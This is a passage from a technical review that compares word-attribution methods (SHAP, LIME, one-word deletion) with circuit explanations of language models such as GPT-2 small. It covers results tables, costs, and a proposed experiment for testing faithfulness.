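|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.569 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.563 | 0.453 | 0.422 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.497 | 0.446 | 0.445 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.591 | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.382 |
| Random scores | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.056 | 0.052 |

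SHAP and LIME did far better than random scores and somewhat better than deleting one word at a time. The difference between SHAP and LIME was small, and it isn't clear that either is better. On sufficiency, KernelSHAP beat LIME in all four columns, and deleting one word at a time beat LIME on the sentence pairs.

The third row applies KernelSHAP to the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) instead of the probability. Probabilities compress changes near 1, as in the invented three-word example, and log-odds avoid this. When Delaunay pooled the results from four models, this version was significantly better than ordinary KernelSHAP on the drop in log-odds, the scale it was designed to explain. The two versions did not differ significantly on the drop in probability, the scale ordinary KernelSHAP was designed to explain.

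The removal rule also affected these results. When a placeholder replaced the missing words, comprehensiveness in the first column fell to 0.584 for KernelSHAP and rose to 0.297 for random scores, narrowing the gap between them from 0.46 to 0.29. This fits Basu and Chakraborty's warning about relying on a single removal rule.

Using 512 copies also left some sampling noise in the rankings. On ten texts, these rankings correlated with those from 1,024 copies at 0.81 to 0.84 for KernelSHAP and 0.78 to 0.79 for LIME.

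### Averaging over the words that could have been there

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities to decide what a missing word might have been. The score of the prompt token at position μ is

A_μ = log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with token μ unknown) ]

The second probability is an average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability at position μ given the rest of the prompt. This is close to the payoff in Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP, but the score is computed with only one token missing at a time and doesn't average over combinations of missing tokens.

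Suppose the response to the IOI prompt is "Mary", with a probability of 0.5. Given the rest of the sentence, three tokens could fill the position of the second "John": "John" with a weight of 0.4, "Mary" with 0.4 and "she" with 0.2. If the response "Mary" has probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.05 respectively, the weighted average is 0.214. The score is ln(0.5/0.214), or 0.85.

The average includes the original token. If that token's weight is w, the average can't fall below w times the original probability, so the score can't exceed ln(1/w). A token that the rest of the prompt makes 99% certain can therefore score at most about 0.01, however much the model's computation depends on it. This limit makes sense for measuring how much information the token added. But a circuit might still use the token, so a low score wouldn't contradict the circuit.

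Shilpika and colleagues applied the score to eight models and seven prompts. The score has no settings to choose and works for responses of any length. Seven prompts are enough to illustrate it but too few to rank it against SHAP or LIME.

The term "attribution graph" can be confusing in work on longer responses. A 2025 paper on a method called CAGE uses it for graphs that link each step of a generated response to the prompt and to earlier steps. The nodes are pieces of text, so the graphs are not circuits and have little in common with the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

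### Tests with planted words

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with deletion by planting words they know should matter. In 2022, Bastings and colleagues added artificial shortcuts, words that revealed the label, to the training data of text classifiers and checked whether word-scoring methods ranked those words first. Some popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts.

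Delaunay put the rule in the instructions instead, so the models needed no retraining. Under these instructions, the model had to classify a routine patient note as urgent if it contained a code word, such as "velvet". In other cases, the rule required any one of two code words, any one of three, or two together. Delaunay kept only the cases in which the model followed the rule, which were about a third for the smallest model and 88% to 97% for the larger ones. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words, counting only as many top-ranked words as the note had code words.

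| Rule | Deleting one word at a time | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Either of two | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Any of three | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Both of two | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Each row covers only 22 to 28 results from four models. The random scores vary so much between rows that they probably come from very few random rankings. Still, KernelSHAP's advantage when any one of several code words is enough is easy to explain. The words are redundant, like two heads that can each supply the name "Mary", and Shapley values give credit to each of them. Deleting one word at a time can miss them, and so can LIME, which gives more weight to copies close to the full text.

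The patient notes from the main test gave a different ranking. Each note contained one or two sentences that determined how urgent the case was, and Delaunay measured what share of the top-ranked words came from them. Deleting one word at a time did best, at 55–56%, followed by LIME at 50–52% and KernelSHAP at 48–49%. Random scores got about 33%. The right answer is less certain here than with code words, because those sentences also contain words such as "with" that a model could reasonably ignore.

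Even perfect precision doesn't show whether a rule requires both of two words or just either one. In both cases, each word's Shapley value is half the total effect. To tell the cases apart, Delaunay measured the difference between the words' joint contribution and the sum of their separate contributions. If the output is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise, this interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when both words are necessary and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when either is enough. An averaged version of this measure identified the right words and the right sign in all 28 either-of-two cases when calculated from log-odds, and in 82% when calculated from probabilities. When both words were necessary, it succeeded in every case with probabilities and in 92% with log-odds.

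## How to set up a direct comparison

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that scores a circuit, SHAP and LIME on the same model and prompts, using the same measure of faithfulness. Several searches found only studies that made part of this comparison. Delaunay tested SHAP and LIME but not a circuit, Mahale tested a circuit but not SHAP or LIME, and Xie and Al-Moubayed applied SHAP to internal features but did not test a circuit or LIME.

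*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that shows word scores and circuits side by side for OLMo-2, a model with seven billion parameters. A second model describes each chart in words, and software checks these descriptions against the data. Between 87% and 92% of the claims about word scores passed, compared with 96% to 98% of those about circuits. These figures measure how well the descriptions match the charts, so they don't show which kind of explanation is more faithful to OLMo-2. The word scores also came from gradients and occlusion, not from SHAP or LIME.

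A direct comparison needs a unit that both kinds of explanation share. There are at least three ways to get one, and each has a drawback.

### Reading word scores off a circuit

A circuit can give scores to words only if it specifies where in the prompt each connection starts. Most automated searches instead add up each connection's score over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes how this causes errors, because positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel and many small scores can outweigh one large one. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% from using a different sample of prompts.

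Their method scores each connection separately at each position and adds connections between positions. For example, a head at the final "to" connects to the second "John" through its query at "to" and its key and value at "John". To score one of these connections, they replace that query, key or value with the one from a corrupted prompt, recalculate the head's output and multiply the change by the gradient. The resulting circuits could be much smaller than circuits without positions and still agree with the full model.

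To get a score for a word, we could add up the scores of all the connections that leave its position at the input. Haklay and colleagues don't do this, and the arithmetic shows why it would work badly. If we use EAP-IG and keep every connection, the total for word i is

Σᵥ score(i → v) = (xᵢ′ − xᵢ) · (average gradient of L with respect to xᵢ)

where xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the numbers that represent the word in the original and corrupted prompts. This is the integrated gradients score for the word, with the corrupted prompt as the starting point. The circuit can change it only by leaving connections out, so the comparison would mostly be between SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. Any word that is the same in both prompts also scores exactly zero. If "Sally" replaces the second "John" and nothing else changes, "Mary" gets no credit at all. Haklay and colleagues replace all three names, which solves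 the problem for "Mary" but not for "store".

Another option is to run the circuit alone on partly deleted prompts and apply SHAP to its output, which gives every word a score. But we would judge these scores against the full model's SHAP scores, so the circuit could at best tie with SHAP. Both versions also reduce the second "John" to one number, which loses the difference between "avoid this name" and "avoid this position".

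### Treating heads as the players

SHAP and LIME can also score heads instead of words, as Neuron Shapley and COAR do for other components. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) gives each attention head a gate that lets the head's output through when set to 1 and blocks it when set to 0. The payoff is the model's performance on a set of texts minus its performance with every gate closed. To explain a single IOI prompt, we would use that prompt's logit difference as the payoff. LIME can fit its linear model to the same gates, and EAP can score whole heads, so every method would rank the same 144 heads.

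Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of heads, so researchers approximate them. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) removes heads in random orders and stops following an order once fewer than half the heads remain. It also stops sampling a head once the sign of that head's value is fairly certain. These shortcuts are enough to decide which heads help with a task, but a comparison also needs the sizes of the values, and the first shortcut leaves out every subset with few heads.

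According to the SHAP documentation, KernelSHAP has selected only the top ten features by default since version 0.47.0, which would leave 134 of the 144 heads without a score. The setting "num_features(144)" keeps them all. LIME's documentation also gives a default of ten features for tables, and DIANNA, a package that runs LIME on text, has the same default for words. Setting LIME's feature selection to "none" removes the limit.

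Even with the right settings, this approach only compares ways of choosing heads. It can't show whether highlighted words faithfully explain the model's output, which is what most people want to know about SHAP and LIME. It also ignores the connections between heads, and scoring each head separately misses effects that depend on several heads. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that scores combinations of features as well as single ones. The researchers applied it to the heads of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answering exam questions, and could remove more heads with it than with a linear model.

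### Predicting the effect of new changes

In the third approach, each explanation predicts how the output will respond to changes that nobody used in computing the explanation. This is the agreement half of Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness. Butler and colleagues test word scores in this way on 1,000 new masked copies of each text. They calculate

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average output)

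An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of these tests because it had been much less faithful than a linear fit, with an R² below zero, in experiments for *SPEX* (2025), the method they build on. The invented three-word example gives the same result. Over its eight copies, R² is −0.31 for the Shapley values, 0.01 for the fit with LIME's weights and 0.63 for the unweighted linear fit. The unweighted fit had to score highest because it minimises the squared errors that R² measures. Other sets of removals would change the ranking, so researchers should choose which changes to test before they see any scores.

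A circuit predicts the model's output on a changed prompt by running on that prompt with the rest of the model ablated. This gives it an advantage over SHAP and LIME, because it recalculates the output each time, while they only add up a dozen fixed numbers. A circuit that contained the whole model would predict perfectly. The test also has to be limited to changes to the prompt, because word scores can't predict the effect of patching attention head 9.9.

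Still, this is the best of the three approaches for the main test, because both kinds of explanation have to predict the same quantity and their predictions can be checked against the full model. Including ProxySPEX would also show how much of a circuit's advantage comes from access to the model's internals. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the model's outputs for masked copies of the input and can summarise the result in about 200 numbers. Unlike SHAP and LIME, it can represent words that matter only in combination. If a circuit beat SHAP and LIME but not ProxySPEX, its advantage could come from handling combinations of words, which doesn't require access to the internals.

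### Matching the other choices

All the methods should explain and predict the logit difference, which equals the log-odds if "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers. The choice between log-odds and probabilities matters most when the model is confident. On Delaunay's yes-or-no questions about patients, where most predictions were close to 0 or 1, KernelSHAP had better sufficiency on log-odds than on probabilities. It is also useful to measure how often an explanation correctly predicts the model's preferred name. Haklay and colleagues similarly check whether the circuit and the full model choose the same token, and they consider this closer to actual behaviour than a ratio of logit differences.

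SHAP scores for one prompt should be compared with a circuit for that prompt. Wu and Barez's best-of-ten method can supply one, but it chooses the circuit with the best faithfulness score on the prompt, so using the same score to compare the circuit with SHAP would favor the circuit. Choosing the circuit with one set of changes and testing it with another avoids this problem. A circuit for the whole task should instead be compared with word scores averaged by role. Results from single prompts are also unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that a component's exact effect varies widely from one input to another and that circuit searches amplify this variation. A comparison should therefore include repeated searches on different samples of prompts.

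The simplest way to match the removal rules is to take every replacement from the same second prompt. If SHAP replaces the second "John" with "Sally", the circuit's ablations should use activations from the Sally prompt. KernelSHAP makes this easy because it accepts any function of a row of numbers. A researcher can give it rows of ones and zeros, with a background of all zeros, and write one function that replaces the words or patches the heads. SHAP, LIME and the head methods can all use that function. The comparison needs at least two removal rules, and researchers should also test each method's scores with the rule that wasn't used to compute them.

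Size is the hardest choice to match. The IOI prompt has 12 words that we can remove if the final "to" stays in place, so five words are 42% of it. Five heads are 3.5% of GPT-2 small's 144. Equal percentages are not much fairer, because 1% of the connections is about 325 separate items. One solution is to count the information needed to list the chosen parts:

| Explanation | Share of the whole | Bits needed to list the parts |
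|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 words | 42% | 10 |
| 5 of 144 heads | 3.5% | 29 |
| 325 of 32,491 connections | 1% | about 2,600 |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The scores would add some bits to each row, but a small circuit would still take far more bits to describe than a few highlighted words. Plotting accuracy against size in bits would show whether the extra detail leads to better predictions. Comparing each explanation with random ones of the same kind and size would also help, since beating 90% of random circuits and beating 90% of random sets of words are at least similar achievements. This control matters because a circuit may do little better than random heads, as Mahale's did.

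### What it would cost

Wu and Barez count two model runs for patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections individually, although one of the two is always the same unchanged run and could be stored. For EAP-IG, they use 20 steps, while Hanna and colleagues use five. By default, KernelSHAP runs the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features.

| Method | Runs for one IOI prompt | Backward passes |
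|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 64,982 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | about 7 | 5 |
| EAP-IG, 20 steps | about 22 | 20 |
| Best of ten circuits, 20 steps | about 220, plus 10 for each circuit size | 200 |
| KernelSHAP, 12 words | 2,072 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values, 12 words | 4,096 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, 144 heads | 2,336 | 0 |
| LIME | 5,000 | 0 |
| Removing one word at a time | 13 | 0 |

For a researcher who already has access to the model's internals, scoring the connections with EAP-IG takes far less computation than SHAP or LIME. Over 500 prompts, KernelSHAP on words takes about a million runs of the model and LIME takes 2.5 million, while EAP-IG with 20 steps takes about 11,000 runs and 10,000 backward passes. All three methods are practical here because the prompts are short and the model is small. Patching each connection would take more than 32 million runs.

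Patching takes many more runs when the circuit distinguishes token positions. The prompt has 14 tokens, counting the comma, which gives roughly half a million connections, including those between positions. Patching them separately would take about a million runs for a single prompt, so a position-aware circuit needs the gradient approximation.

The comparison between SHAP, LIME and ProxySPEX would be fairer if every method used the same number of model runs, each with some features masked. Butler and colleagues do this, using from 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs for n features. That is 86 to 344 runs for 12 words and about 2,100 to 8,300 for 144 attention heads. KernelSHAP's default number of runs is therefore well above the range for the words of an IOI prompt, but near the bottom of the range for heads.

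### An experiment on two tasks

Haklay and colleagues ran the first task, IOI, on GPT-2 small and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They ran the second, Winobias, only on the Llama model. Winobias is a set of sentences about people in different professions, such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". The researchers add "The pronoun she refers to the" and measure the logit difference between the two professions. The Winobias sentences vary in wording and length and include stereotypes that can mislead the model, so they are closer to ordinary text than the IOI prompts.

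One way to find a shared circuit for sentences of different lengths is to divide each sentence into labelled spans and treat each span as one position. This has worked well with spans that a language model chose with the help of word scores, but a comparison should use spans that people chose, so that the circuit doesn't already depend on word scores. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so indirect object identification (IOI) prompts that begin with the recipient need a separate circuit from those that begin with the subject. Franco and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-2 small processes the two orders differently anyway.

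The experiment could go as follows:

1. Take 500 prompts for finding circuits and choosing settings, and another 500 for testing, as Haklay and colleagues do. They kept only IOI prompts that the model answered correctly, but the test should include its mistakes. At least two templates should appear only in the test.
2. For each test prompt, compute word scores with SHAP, LIME, ProxySPEX, integrated gradients and removal of one word at a time. Find a circuit for the prompt with plain EAP-IG and with best-of-ten. Also test the circuit for the whole task.
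3. Make 200 new versions of each test prompt by replacing between one and all of the removable words with words of the same kind, such as a name with a name. SHAP, LIME and the circuit searches must not have used these replacements. Leaving out some deletions wouldn't work for a short prompt, because exact Shapley values use all 4,096 combinations.
4. Record the full model's logit difference on each version and the prediction from each explanation. For word scores, the prediction is the original logit difference minus the scores of the replaced words. ProxySPEX also uses its scores for combinations.
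5. Calculate each explanation's average error in logits for each prompt. Unlike a ratio, this can't become huge when the divisor is close to zero.
6. Repeat this for every number of words from 1 to 12 (or the number in the Winobias sentence) and for ten circuit sizes, as Mueller and colleagues do for their curves. Then repeat everything with deletion as the removal rule.

A separate test would rank attention heads with each of SHAP, LIME, EAP-IG and patching one head at a time, then keep the top-ranked heads and ablate the others. By default, SHAP would run the Llama model 4,096 times for its 1,024 heads, or only four times per head, so this test should begin with GPT-2 small, which has fewer heads.

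The random controls should include shuffled word scores, which keep the sizes of the scores but assign them to the wrong words, and at least 50 random circuits of each size. A circuit for a different task is a more demanding control. Rai and colleagues tested circuits with 5% of the connections in a Llama model of the same size. On IOI, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.04, compared with 1.06 for the IOI circuit. This suggests that the IOI circuit's success isn't just due to connections the model needs for every task.

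Another control is to run the whole search on a model with random weights. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, the replication that found circuits for nonsense answers, mentions earlier work in which masking parts of an untrained network was enough for it to do well on image tasks. If a search finds an accurate IOI circuit in a random network, finding one in GPT-2 small is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit. This control matters most for methods that choose among many candidate circuits.

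It would also help to check the circuits before the comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* offers statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. Circuits deliberately built into a model matched these ideals, but circuits discovered in trained transformers did so to varying degrees. If the IOI circuit failed these tests badly, a loss to SHAP would show a problem with this circuit and not necessarily with circuits in general.

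Since every method explains the same prompts, researchers should analyze the difference between two methods' errors on each prompt. This removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder to explain than others. Wu and Barez compare their best and worst circuits with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks these differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. The test would work here too, except that it assumes the prompts are independent, and prompts from the same template are not. Five hundred IOI prompts from 15 templates may contain little more information than 15 separate results, so researchers should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole templates. They should also choose one main comparison in advance, such as best-of-ten circuits against SHAP, and correct the others for the number of tests.

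### What the results would mean

The result would favour circuits if they predicted the model's behaviour on the new prompts better than SHAP, LIME and ProxySPEX under both removal rules, including on templates that appeared only in the test. Small circuits would have to do this too, because large ones are close to the full model. A circuit that predicted better only on familiar templates might have captured their wording rather than how the model does the task.

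If word scores predicted the model's responses to the new prompts at least as well as circuits of any reasonable size, there would be little reason to use a circuit to predict how a model responds to edited text, though a developer might still need one to change the model. If SHAP also did best in the separate test on heads, that would support Shapley's formula and suggest using SHAP to find better circuits.

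Some results would show only that the two kinds of explanation are suited to different questions. For example, word scores might be better at predicting the effect of deleting words, and circuits at predicting the effect of swapping names. Which method predicts better might also depend on the removal rule, as Miller and colleagues' results for circuits suggest. Low agreement between the words that SHAP ranks highly and the positions where a circuit starts wouldn't count against either method, since a head can attend to a word that hardly affects the answer on its own.

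The IOI task offers a good test of such a difference. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small avoids "John" partly by name and partly by position. Researchers could change the signals inside the model so that the name signal points to "John" and the position signal points to "Mary". A circuit that includes both signals predicts which name the model will prefer, while SHAP and LIME scores for the words of the prompt give no prediction. If the circuit's prediction were right, the circuit would explain something that the word scores can't express, even if SHAP had done better on every test with edited prompts.
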